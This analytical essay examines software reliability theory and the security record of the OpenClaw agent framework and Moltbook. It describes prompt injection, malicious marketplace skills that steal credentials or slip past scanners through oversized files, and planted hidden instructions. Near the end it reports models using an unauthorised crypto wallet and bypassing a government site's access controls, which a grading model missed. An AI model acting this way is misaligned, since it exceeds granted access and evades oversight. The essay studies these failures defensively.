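Software usually contains a few faults that cause trouble often and many that almost never do. The classic evidence is E. N. Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. Littlewood and Strigini report from his data that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Adams also found that a small share of the hidden faults causes most of the failures in use, as Fenton and Neil report in *Software metrics* (1999).

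Frequent faults turn up first, so testing improves a program more slowly as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Wide use makes rare faults matter. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about 20 times a year across 100,000 machines that run all the time. A wide release therefore exposes faults that a small test would miss, but a small group of users would probably never have encountered them either.

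Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software, which is partly why it remains important. IBM had usage figures because it charged by machine usage. More recent data sets record downloads, installations or page views, which don't measure use. The public figures for OpenClaw don't measure it either, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of reports.

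Even without a usage count, the failure rate from the remaining faults has an upper limit. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that if a program starts with N faults and is used for a time t, and each fault is repaired when it first causes a failure, the average failure rate afterwards is at most N/(et), where e is about 2.718.

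*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002) gives a short derivation of an upper limit on the failure rate. A fault that causes λ failures a day has a probability of e^(−λt) of still being there after t days, so its expected contribution to future failures is λe^(−λt) a day. If λ is large, somebody has almost certainly found and repaired the fault. If λ is tiny, the fault is probably still there but rarely causes a failure. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). N faults together therefore contribute at most N/(et) failures a day, whatever their individual rates.

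For example, after 100 days, an agent that had 200 failure modes at release would cause on average at most 0.74 failures a day across all its users. This bound doesn't depend on the number of users, so with a hundred times as many users, the bound on failures per task would be a hundred times lower.

This result favors release, but it assumes that somebody reports every failure and repairs it at once. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider faults that cause d failures before anyone corrects them, which raises the bound to Nd/(et). By the arithmetic above, d is 1/r, so if users report 1% of failures, the bound for the same agent after 100 days is 74 failures a day instead of 0.74. Better reporting would lower this daily bound, but adding users would not.

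The bound is pessimistic because it gives every fault the worst possible failure rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003), Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that failure rates vary widely from fault to fault, in a pattern that fits data from IBM and Stratus operating systems. This lowers the bound by a factor of two or three for complex software.

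A more serious problem is that the theory assumes no new faults are introduced. 爱范儿 reports that OpenClaw 2.0 contained more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all those the project had ever merged. Anderson explains that new code tends to account for most of a program's unreliability, and that developers can add it fast enough to cancel the gains from repair. Repairs can introduce faults too. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the program worse as better. An owner may also introduce new failures by switching an agent to a different language model.

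### Who finds the flaw first

A public release gives thieves and helpful users the same chance to study an agent. Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, making a system's flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. His theorem is about how open a system is, for example whether its source code is public, and not about how many people use it. OpenClaw's release combined public source code with wide use.

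The proof starts from a standard result about large programs. After a long period of testing and repair, the chance that the next test exposes a flaw is about K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K reflects the quality of the original code. If hiding the source code makes flaws five times harder to find, an attacker who arrives after the testing is finished will need five times as long to find any given flaw. But if the defenders also had to test without the source code, their t hours achieved only as much as t/5 hours with it, and they left enough extra flaws to cancel the attacker's disadvantage.

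Wider use exposes a failure sooner, but it does not change the odds that a criminal learns to exploit the failure before anyone reports it. Suppose that each occurrence of a failure has a 1% chance of producing a report and a 0.1% chance of showing a criminal how to exploit it. The criminal then learns of it before it is reported in about one case out of eleven, whether the agent performs a thousand tasks a day or two million. Better reporting would lower that proportion.

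Anderson's theorem assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people discover them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson did not claim that real systems meet these conditions, and the theorem is useful because it draws attention to how they don't.

Delays in installing fixes usually help attackers. Anderson wrote that most network attacks at the time used flaws that were already public and had a fix. He also discusses Eric Rescorla's argument that publishing a fix can do more harm than good, because it makes unpatched machines trivial to attack and patched software only slightly harder to attack. That argument depends on flaws being so numerous that removing one makes little difference. Where it applies, the problem is especially serious for an open framework, because its maintainers cannot update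 other people's copies.

Having many rare flaws in a system also favours attackers, who need only one. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker can expect to find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find and fix about a thousand, but the chance that these include the one the attacker uses is only 0.1%.

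Flaws are often related, so one discovery leads to others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders took an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Other departures from the ideal favour openness. Programmers may take more care with code that strangers will read, and users of open software may be more willing and better able to report problems. Release also attracts hostile testers, who Anderson says are often much better at finding flaws than evaluators the vendor pays. In the early 1990s, the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer get the programme legally, so they put considerable effort into breaking the system. Such attacks help defenders only if they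 learn what the attackers found.

Anderson's comparison of Windows and Linux suggests that the number of users alone is a poor guide to how well a system has been tested. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so other things being equal, it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Yet people reported about fifty security flaws a year in each. Anderson inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. The comparison is rough, because it counts only reported flaws and Windows attracted more hostility.

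### Failures that need a crowd

The arithmetic so far assumes that p is a fixed property of the agent, but it also depends on the inputs, which attackers can choose. The rule of three therefore bounds the failure rate only for tasks like those already tried. An agent might obey a certain hidden instruction every time it meets one, yet complete a million tasks without failing because ordinary web pages almost never contain that instruction. Those tasks would not show how the agent handles a page written by a thief.

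Testers in a laboratory can make a failure more likely by attacking the agent deliberately. If they raise its chance from one in a million tasks to one in a hundred, a laboratory that runs 1,000 tasks a day would see it within hours. Skilled testers can therefore find the weaknesses they think of without a very large number of users.

Some attacks, however, do not happen until a system is popular. Suppose a thief must spend $5,000 to prepare a harmful skill and make it look trustworthy in a public market. One in a hundred users of the framework will install it, and each installation yields $50. The thief earns an average of 50 cents per framework user, so the attack is profitable only if the framework has more than 10,000 users. In a pilot with 1,000 users, it would bring in only $500, so the thief would have no financial reason to attempt it.

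In such a pilot p is zero, however long the pilot lasts and however closely its staff watch, because the failure does not yet exist. The arithmetic that made the pilot look much better than release therefore does not apply. Real attackers do seem to consider the size of the audience. Anderson suggests that Windows attracted more of them partly because one successful method gave access to more machines. On Moltbook, crypto scams arrived within days of the network becoming popular.

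The strongest point in favour of public release is that it shows how real thieves behave. Researchers can find a weakness by putting a harmful skill in a private market and seeing whether agents install it. But they have to guess which attacks thieves will find worthwhile, how thieves will fake a good reputation, and what they'll try after the market removes their first attempt. Researchers can learn these things reliably only by watching people with a real chance of profit, who come when there are enough users to rob.

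The point supports wide use more clearly than it supports release with no cap on users. In the example, the attack becomes profitable at 10,000 users. A developer who added users gradually would meet the first thieves at around that number, with far fewer people exposed than if hundreds of thousands had already joined. But the developer would not know the threshold in advance, and some attacks may need many more users.

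The benefit is also somewhat circular, because the release attracts the thieves whose methods it then reveals. A developer who kept the agent to a small group of users would have had less need to learn about those methods. The knowledge justifies the harm mainly if many people were going to use such agents anyway, which is a reasonable assumption for open frameworks because any programmer can publish one.

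## What the release of OpenClaw brought to light

OpenClaw is a real case for testing these arguments. Between January and October 2026, its maintainers, security companies, academics and ordinary users reported many faults, and it is often clear how they found them. The method matters as much as the number of faults, because a fault found by reading the code supports publishing code but is weak evidence that hundreds of thousands of people needed to run the agent.

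### More than five hundred published flaws

By OpenClaw's own figures, the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 as security advisories, which are formal notices of a vulnerability, and closed 746 as invalid. The other 28 were presumably still undecided. Of the 109 reports marked critical, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95.

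The maintainers decide which reports are valid, and they close any that describe intended behavior, such as an agent running commands. Many of the closed reports were worthless by any standard, but a critic who finds OpenClaw's rules too lax would probably say that some of the others describe flaws.

Outside counts suggest a similar scale. IMDA noted that a public database listed over 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April, more than 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical. The database covers flaws with a number in the international CVE catalogue, which not every advisory gets. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 advisories up to 15 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 up to 15 May. Together with the project's count of 535 for the end of April, these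 figures amount to four or five newly published flaws a day for a month. Steinberger wrote that incoming reports had dropped significantly by then. Both can be true, since a flaw may take weeks to go from report to publication, but there were still real flaws to find.

None of these counts measures harm. An advisory means that somebody could have exploited a flaw, and usually nobody knows whether anyone did.

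Suwansathit and colleagues sorted their 470 advisories by the part of the software at fault.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's network connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Link between the model's output and the tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plug-ins | 28 | 6.0% |
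| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

The same few mistakes recur throughout the 470 advisories. OpenClaw connects to 15 chat services through separate pieces of code, and many of these recognised an approved sender by a detail that the sender could change. The rules on commands had a similar weakness. They judged a command by its wording, but an operating system accepts many wordings for the same command, so each repair missed other wordings. Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of the flaws to the choice to let each part of the program decide separately whom to trust.

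Rating flaws individually can also be misleading. An outsider could combine three flaws, each rated moderate or high, to run commands on the owner's machine without logging in.

Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, where prompt injection happens. This doesn't mean prompt injection is rare, because advisories mostly record mistakes that a programmer can correct in the code, and a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions can't be corrected that way.

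### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Criminals attacked OpenClaw's users mainly through ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills. In January the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had shown how easy this would be by uploading a harmless skill called "What Would Elon Do", which told anyone who ran it that they had just been hacked. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* recounts that he also wrote a script to add 4,000 false downloads, because users took a high download count as a sign of safety.

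Thieves began uploading malicious skills at about the same time. Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills* (2026) dates the first wave, of at least 14 skills, to between 27 and 29 January. By 1 February there were more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The security company Koi then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

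Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that most of the malicious skills posed as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet, a YouTube video summariser or an automatic updater. Their instructions told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. Because the user installed the malware, the attackers did not need to deceive the language model. A few skills worked differently. One, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to the skill's author.

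Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal, and on 2 or 3 February Steinberger added a button for users to report suspicious skills. Automatic screening followed on 7 February (Penligent, *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, 2026), six days after Koi's audit and eleven after the first known uploads. OpenClaw now sends every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, where a language model reads the whole skill and summarises what the skill would do. ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and rechecks all active skills daily.

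By 16 February Koi's count had risen to 824. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to under 8%. The count includes every malicious skill Koi had found, some of which may no longer have been on the marketplace. Koi did not count victims. It sells protection against this kind of attack, but other security firms and ThaiCERT described the same campaign.

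Malicious skills continued to appear despite screening. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026), dated 25 June, reported further examples, including two that stole data from Apple computers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one skill whose author had made the file too large for the scanners, so it passed both VirusTotal and ClawHub's own check. Two others made money in ways that Unit 42 considered new. One inserted its author's commission links while the agent worked, and the other used the agent for front-running, which generally means trading ahead of an order known to be coming.

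The automatic check also wrongly marked some honest authors' skills as suspicious. In one month in spring, the ClawHub team closed about 460 appeals from these authors.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, the social network for agents, had been public for only a few days when the security company Wiz examined it on 31 January. Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key that gave anyone access to the entire database. *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz's report, lists 1.5 million login tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and some 4,000 private conversations between agents among the contents. A few conversations contained working passwords for other services, such as keys to paid OpenAI accounts.

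Wiz could also edit any post on the site. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could have planted hidden instructions that reached all of them at once.

Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC. Moltbook closed the most sensitive tables 83 minutes later, but Wiz kept finding more openings, and Moltbook made the last repair at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Moltbook could act this quickly because it ran on one database under one operator. The repairs could not undo any copying that had already happened. O'Reilly had found the same opening independently, so malicious visitors could have found it too.

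The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents Moltbook advertised belonged to only about 17,000 people, so using the advertised number to measure how many people had tried agents would overstate adoption by a factor of 88. A person could post while posing as an agent, too.

The cause was a missing access rule, a common error with a standard fix in the database software. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left the coding to an AI. A competent reviewer would very likely have caught the error before launch.

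### What users reported

Advisories come mostly from people who look for flaws. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, October 2026) is the best source so far on the experience of people who simply use OpenClaw. It draws on more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July, and 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's public GitHub issue tracker.

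Two language models read the Reddit posts separately, with instructions to err on the side of including too much. Both flagged 1,218 posts. Two people then read each of these, with a third to settle disagreements, and kept the 162 that described a concrete security concern about OpenClaw. The same kind of review reduced the 358 GitHub issues to 180.

The researchers also checked 500 posts that at least one of the models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean roughly 140 missed posts among the 24,000 or so rejected. The true number of relevant posts could therefore be nearly twice the number they kept, so Akhond and colleagues treat their counts as minimums.

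The reports described 521 instances of software weaknesses, which fell into 59 types in a standard catalogue. Access problems made up 35%, including weak logins, overly broad permissions, and agents that exceeded what their owners had allowed. One user connected OpenClaw to two chat services and found it sending messages the user had not permitted. Another 18% concerned private information exposed to the wrong person or program, and 17% concerned untrusted content, including prompt injection, that could steer the agent or get past a check. Unsafe skills and other add-ons accounted for most of a further 12%.

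Some of the smaller categories contain failures that would rarely appear in an advisory. One owner's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and in six hours used about two million tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. Other owners complained that OpenClaw did not keep an adequate record of what an agent had done.

The comments below the Reddit posts contained 543 usable suggestions:

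- The largest group, 27%, advised giving the agent less access. One user suggested an account for the agent that could propose changes to code but do nothing else.
- Another 17% advised isolating the agent from the rest of the computer.
- Monitoring accounted for 14%, and care with skills for 12%.
- Protecting passwords, requiring human approval and limiting network access each made up about 10%.

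This advice is sound, and nearly all of it is ordinary security practice that predates OpenClaw. Akhond and colleagues conclude that users were making up for missing safeguards that should have been built into the software.

The study did not confirm that each reported weakness was real, and it does not show how common each one is among users in general. It was also limited in what it could discover, because the researchers matched every report to an existing catalogue. Even a very unusual failure would appear under a familiar name.

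### Which findings needed a release

Many of the problems that the release vividly illustrated were already known. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) divides the risks of such agents into prompt injection, harmful mistakes without an attacker, malicious extensions, and the usual weaknesses of software connected to a network. Security specialists knew about all four before November 2025. O'Reilly told 404 Media that every flaw he had found had been "plaguing traditional software for decades", and Koi had seen the same pattern of malicious add-ons in older marketplaces for code. Prompt injection and excessive permissions could be foreseen from a description of OpenClaw alone, since it reads strangers' messages and by default can do whatever its owner can.

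A second group consists of mistakes that a code review would have caught. To test how many an automatic review could find, Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the faulty code behind 217 advisories published from April onwards. With their standard rules, the two scanners together flagged 31% of the cases. The researchers then wrote rules suited to agents, which raised Semgrep's share from 22% to 67% and CodeQL's from 14% to 75%. The improvement was especially large for some kinds of flaw. In 15 of the full set of 446 cases, a disguised link could lead the agent to a file outside its permitted folder. Semgrep's standard rules missed all 15, and the new rules caught 13.

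These figures somewhat overstate how well the scanners performed. A scanner succeeded in the test if it flagged anything in a file that the later repair changed, even if it pointed to the wrong line. In June, the researchers ran the new rules on OpenClaw's then-current code and found that only six of the 50 warnings they checked by hand were real problems.

Zhang and colleagues derived the new rules from 229 advisories published before April, so nobody could have used them before OpenClaw came out. On this evidence, standard scanners would have caught a substantial minority of the flaws before release, and the better scanners exist partly because the code and its flaws were published.

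Experts who read the code can find flaws that scanners miss. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the first 73 advisories, published by mid-February, to a coordinated audit. The security company AISLE found the flaws behind 15 of them in about two weeks, using an AI system that examined the code. AISLE sells this service and had reason to publicise its success, but it needed access only to the code, not to users.

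A supporter of release can reply that nobody would have examined a hobby project so thoroughly if it had not become famous. Steinberger says as much when he calls each catalogued flaw in OpenClaw "a career trophy" for the person who finds it. The reply is fair, but it means that in these cases the release deserves credit for attracting experts, who then found flaws that did not depend on wide adoption. A company with money can hire such experts before it has any users, which a hobbyist usually can't do, though such help is becoming easier to get. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which professional security engineers look for flaws in open-source projects, check each finding before it reaches the maintainers, and help to write the repair.

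Fewer of the findings needed real use, and most of those concern people. Laboratory tests could have shown that an exposed installation was dangerous, and the maintainers could write instructions for setting up OpenClaw safely, but no one could know before release how many owners would ignore them. *ASTELD* (2026), which uses OpenClaw to test a scheme for classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 had serious security risks, and attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 by known methods.

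The release also showed how thieves would exploit ClawHub. O'Reilly's harmless skill had proved that an attack through ClawHub would work, but it could not have shown which disguises thieves would choose, that 335 skills would come from what looked like one group, or that an attacker would defeat the scanners by making a file too large. In the two weeks after its first audit, Koi also found about 25 new kinds of disguise, including fake tools for checking whether skills were safe. The malicious uploads began just as OpenClaw was becoming famous, which fits the previous section's example of an attack that is profitable only once there are enough users.

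Some failures in ordinary use, such as an agent wasting money all night or sending messages nobody asked for, may never appear in a short test. Finding them required real tasks and time, but it is much less clear that it required a large number of users. A few hundred volunteers running the agent for several weeks might well have met both problems.

### What the maintainers repaired and what they kept

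Besides correcting individual flaws, the maintainers changed how they build OpenClaw. They moved many functions out of the core program into optional plug-ins, so attackers have fewer places to try. Automatic tests now run an agent through complete tasks whenever someone proposes a change, and several scanners, including Semgrep and CodeQL, check the code before the maintainers accept it. O'Reilly, who had hacked ClawHub in January, became the project's lead security adviser.

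Reports on GitHub led to some of the repairs. After one user pointed out that owners could not easily see what an agent was about to do, the maintainers added a screen that lists pending actions and asks for approval. Another report led them to improve the logs, which had made it hard to reconstruct a prompt injection. When Akhond and colleagues collected their 180 issues, 137 were closed and 43 were still open.

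In September the project announced the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, carried out under OpenAI's programme and summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low, and the maintainers fixed all those that required action. The auditors found no critical flaws, which is encouraging after the 14 published by April, although the two counts come from different kinds of search. Several flaws involved permissions that OpenClaw failed to track during long tasks, so that, for instance, an agent could continue a job after its owner had withdrawn the access it was using. Ten months after release, paid experts working with AI tools were still finding flaws that users had not reported.

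Other weaknesses remain because the maintainers regard them as part of the design, which assumes that each agent has one trusted owner. They cited this assumption in replying to *Agents of Chaos*, a controlled study in which researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents, and added that the researchers had switched off the safeguards. Skills can also lead an agent to do harm through ordinary sentences alone, which OpenClaw concedes a virus scanner will not recognise. IMDA notes that the industry still lacks common standards for giving an agent narrow permissions, so OpenClaw could not solve that problem alone.

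Version 2.0, released at the end of August, focused on ease of use. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists a rebuilt browser app and cloud sessions that several people can share. OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted owner, so shared sessions are an awkward fit unless everyone in them trusts everyone else. The new version also offered a sandbox for untrusted code and a separate password store. But sandboxing was still off by default and the store was not encrypted, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (ClawBeat, 2026), which summarizes a report in The Register.

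The project was still active in the autumn. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), the notes for an October release, lists full backups and a way to see which skills are installed, and the documentation now has a page on whom the software trusts. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a user's test that month of the September version, run on a home computer with a small language model. The agent could read, change and delete files outside the folder set aside for it. One informal test with one model is weak evidence, but the result is to be expected from the default settings. OpenClaw's built-in security check had marked the disabled sandbox as a critical problem before the test.

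## Which failures get noticed

The known faults in OpenClaw are the ones somebody found and reported. For the public to learn of a failure, somebody has to see it, recognise it as a failure, know whom to tell, have a reason to tell them, and convince them that it happened. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe similar stages of filtering for incident databases and point out that the biases at each stage multiply.

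The table follows two failures through these filters, with invented figures.

| Filter | Agent deletes a folder | Agent leaks a password |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sees it | 90% | 5% |
| They recognise it as a failure | 90% | 50% |
| They know whom to tell | 50% | 50% |
| They have a reason to tell | 20% | 20% |
| The person they tell believes them | 90% | 60% |
| Share of occurrences that become known | 7.3% | 0.15% |

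The bottom row is the reporting probability used earlier to estimate how fast a release exposes a failure. If both failures were equally common, the public would hear of almost 50 deletions for every leak. Suppose the developer then publishes a clear address for complaints, and reports of both failures double. The ratio stays the same. More reports give a more accurate picture of how common each failure is only if they cover the failures that people were missing.

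### What each filter removes

Some failures go unnoticed, such as a leaked password whose owner never learns of the leak. Even a company with full records can miss a failure for months. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's public incident page listed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 26 June, for example, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment to complete a task. OpenAI had a record of the model's written reasoning but did not discover the incident until September.

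People can also see what an agent did without recognising a failure. In another of OpenAI's cases, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model that graded the work did not consistently flag this. Slow harms are also hard to recognise. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that harms such as growing dependence rarely produce a single event to report. An agent that overpays slightly on every order, or forwards a few private messages a month, would be easy to miss for the same reason.

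Harm to strangers often goes unreported because the victims don't know whom to tell. Someone whose private email leaks from a friend's inbox may not know that the friend has an agent. Website owners can also struggle to identify who is responsible. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce found agents misusing the sites of several US federal and state agencies, but it could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). A small business that notices odd traffic is much less likely to trace it. Reporting can be difficult even inside a company. In September 2026 OpenAI was still rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

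Embarrassing losses tend to go unreported. A person who lost money after giving an agent access to a bank account may prefer to keep quiet, and so may a company that exposed its customers' data, unless the law requires a report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US securities regulator. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the study could not determine whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had concealed the cost. Near misses also tend to go unreported, because nobody has a loss to recover. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about failed attacks, which attackers have no reason to announce.

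Finally, the person who receives a report has to believe it. OpenClaw's maintainers closed more security reports as invalid than they published, and anyone who sorts through that many invalid reports may dismiss a valid one. Hoaxes make this harder, because an honest report of very strange behaviour can sound just like one.

### Staged posts on Moltbook

The filters make quiet failures seem rarer than they are. People overestimate how common vivid failures are, because stories about them get repeated whether or not they are true, and some people invent such stories because they spread.

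*Form Without Function* (2026) found that more than half of the posts on Moltbook, the social network for agents, received no upvotes, while the most popular received 7,858. Most people knew the site only from screenshots of a few popular posts. Harlan Stewart of MIRI looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist, according to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*. Business Today (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had shared a post that MIT Technology Review traced to a human pretending to be a bot.

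These examples do not mean that most of Moltbook was fake. Stewart told Fortune (2026) that it was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between. Viral posts can be mostly staged even when staging is rare. Suppose that people stage 1% of posts, and that a staged post is 200 times as likely to go viral as an unstaged one because its author designed it to. About two-thirds of viral posts would then be staged.

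*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure human influence. OpenClaw agents typically check Moltbook on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who tells an agent to post disturbs that rhythm. Li measured the irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap, so a perfectly regular agent scores zero.

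Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous. 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human prompting, and 29.9% fell in between. Li could not classify the other 82% of all agents because they had posted too little.

The first figure is probably too low, because an agent on a schedule still decides at each check whether to post. If it posts at random after a fraction q of its checks, its coefficient is √(1 − q). An agent that posted after half of its checks would score about 0.71 and be classed as uncertain, even if nobody had prompted it. A person could write a script that posts on a perfect schedule, and Li's method would count its posts as autonomous.

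Li also looked for the origins of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributes four to people, but the timing evidence covers only three. The manifestos came from an account in the uncertain group, and Li counts them as human because they became about seven times rarer after the site was offline for 44 hours. Fading interest in the theme could also explain that drop.

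Li's main check on the method is the outage, when every agent's login stopped working and its owner had to restore it. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts posting had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which fits the idea that people were actively running those accounts. But over the first four days, the autonomous share was much higher than before the outage. Li explains that scheduled agents needed no manual help to return, which contradicts the claim that owners had to restore every login. The study is good evidence that people influenced much of Moltbook, but its percentages are rough.

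*Mind Viruses* (2026), a separate study, found the same pattern in a post that asked agents to copy it, save it in their memory and keep spreading it. The study traced most of the copies to seven accounts that posted in sync and were probably controlled by one person. Some other agents followed the instructions, but the message did not spread from them, and they stopped posting it when the seven accounts did.

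Even a post that an agent wrote may reflect what its owner wanted. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026), called such posts "more puppetry than autonomy". *When Agents Talk* (2026) is more cautious, explaining that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and posting rules, but that some leave the agent much more freedom than others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander also discusses whether agents' stories about their own lives are true. An agent that complains that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site may have no such owner or site. A staged post can still show what an agent will do when told to, but it is poor evidence of what agents do unprompted.

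Security researchers have milder reasons to exaggerate. Finding a serious flaw can build a researcher's reputation and bring customers to a company that sells protection. Most of the OpenClaw reports marked critical never became advisories. Even an accurate title can mislead, because researchers usually name a flaw after the worst thing an attacker could do with it. A reader who sees only the title may assume that somebody has done it.

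### What incident databases leave out

Several organisations keep public databases of AI failures, drawn mostly from news reports. When Mengesha and colleagues compared two of the largest, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 9,218. The OECD monitor also listed 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

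Much of this difference comes from how the databases work. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The OECD uses language models to sort a stream of news. It groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so an incident that returns to the news a month later, perhaps because of a lawsuit, may count twice.

A few people's habits can also shape a database. 123 named contributors sent 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one prolific contributor stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones were no longer interesting, or when time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of the attention it received.

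The sources are mostly in English and favour sudden, surprising events. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAC, another incident database, were in the United States and 6.5% in the United Kingdom. Victims' own accounts are often missing too. In the study of incidents involving children, every account came from an adult or an institution, such as a journalist or a regulator. These databases are likely to record an agent that publicly attacks a programmer, but will probably never include one that quietly rejects good job applicants in a language few journalists read.

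These biases can change over time, so they distort trends as well as totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how people report more incidents as AI attracts more attention, but journalists lose interest in each one as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper. Companies' own figures, such as the number of accounts they ban, have a different bias because they rise when a company spends more on looking for abuse.

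Entries can also differ greatly in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users, so the estimated number of harmful cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

A biased database of agent failures reveals little by itself about how common each kind of failure is. Suppose that 70% of recorded failures are deletions and that half of all failures go unrecorded. The true share of deletions could then be anywhere from 35%, if none of the unrecorded failures is a deletion, to 85%, if all of them are. If 90% of failures go unrecorded, the range widens to between 7% and 97%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of this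 kind, developed by the economist Charles Manski, for judging how far missing reports could change a result.

### Tens of thousands of incidents, out of how many?

The public appears to see only a small share of AI agents' failures. On 26 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) attributes the figure to unnamed sources. Three weeks later, OpenAI's public page still listed only 19 incidents, which would be about one in a thousand even if the total were as low as 20,000.

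Most of the incidents in this comparison had no known effect in the real world, so it does not show that the companies hid 999 serious failures for each one they disclosed. Some incidents were failed attempts to get past a restriction. Others came from stress tests, in which the companies deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A company that tests its models harder will record more of these incidents, so a high count can reflect more careful testing.

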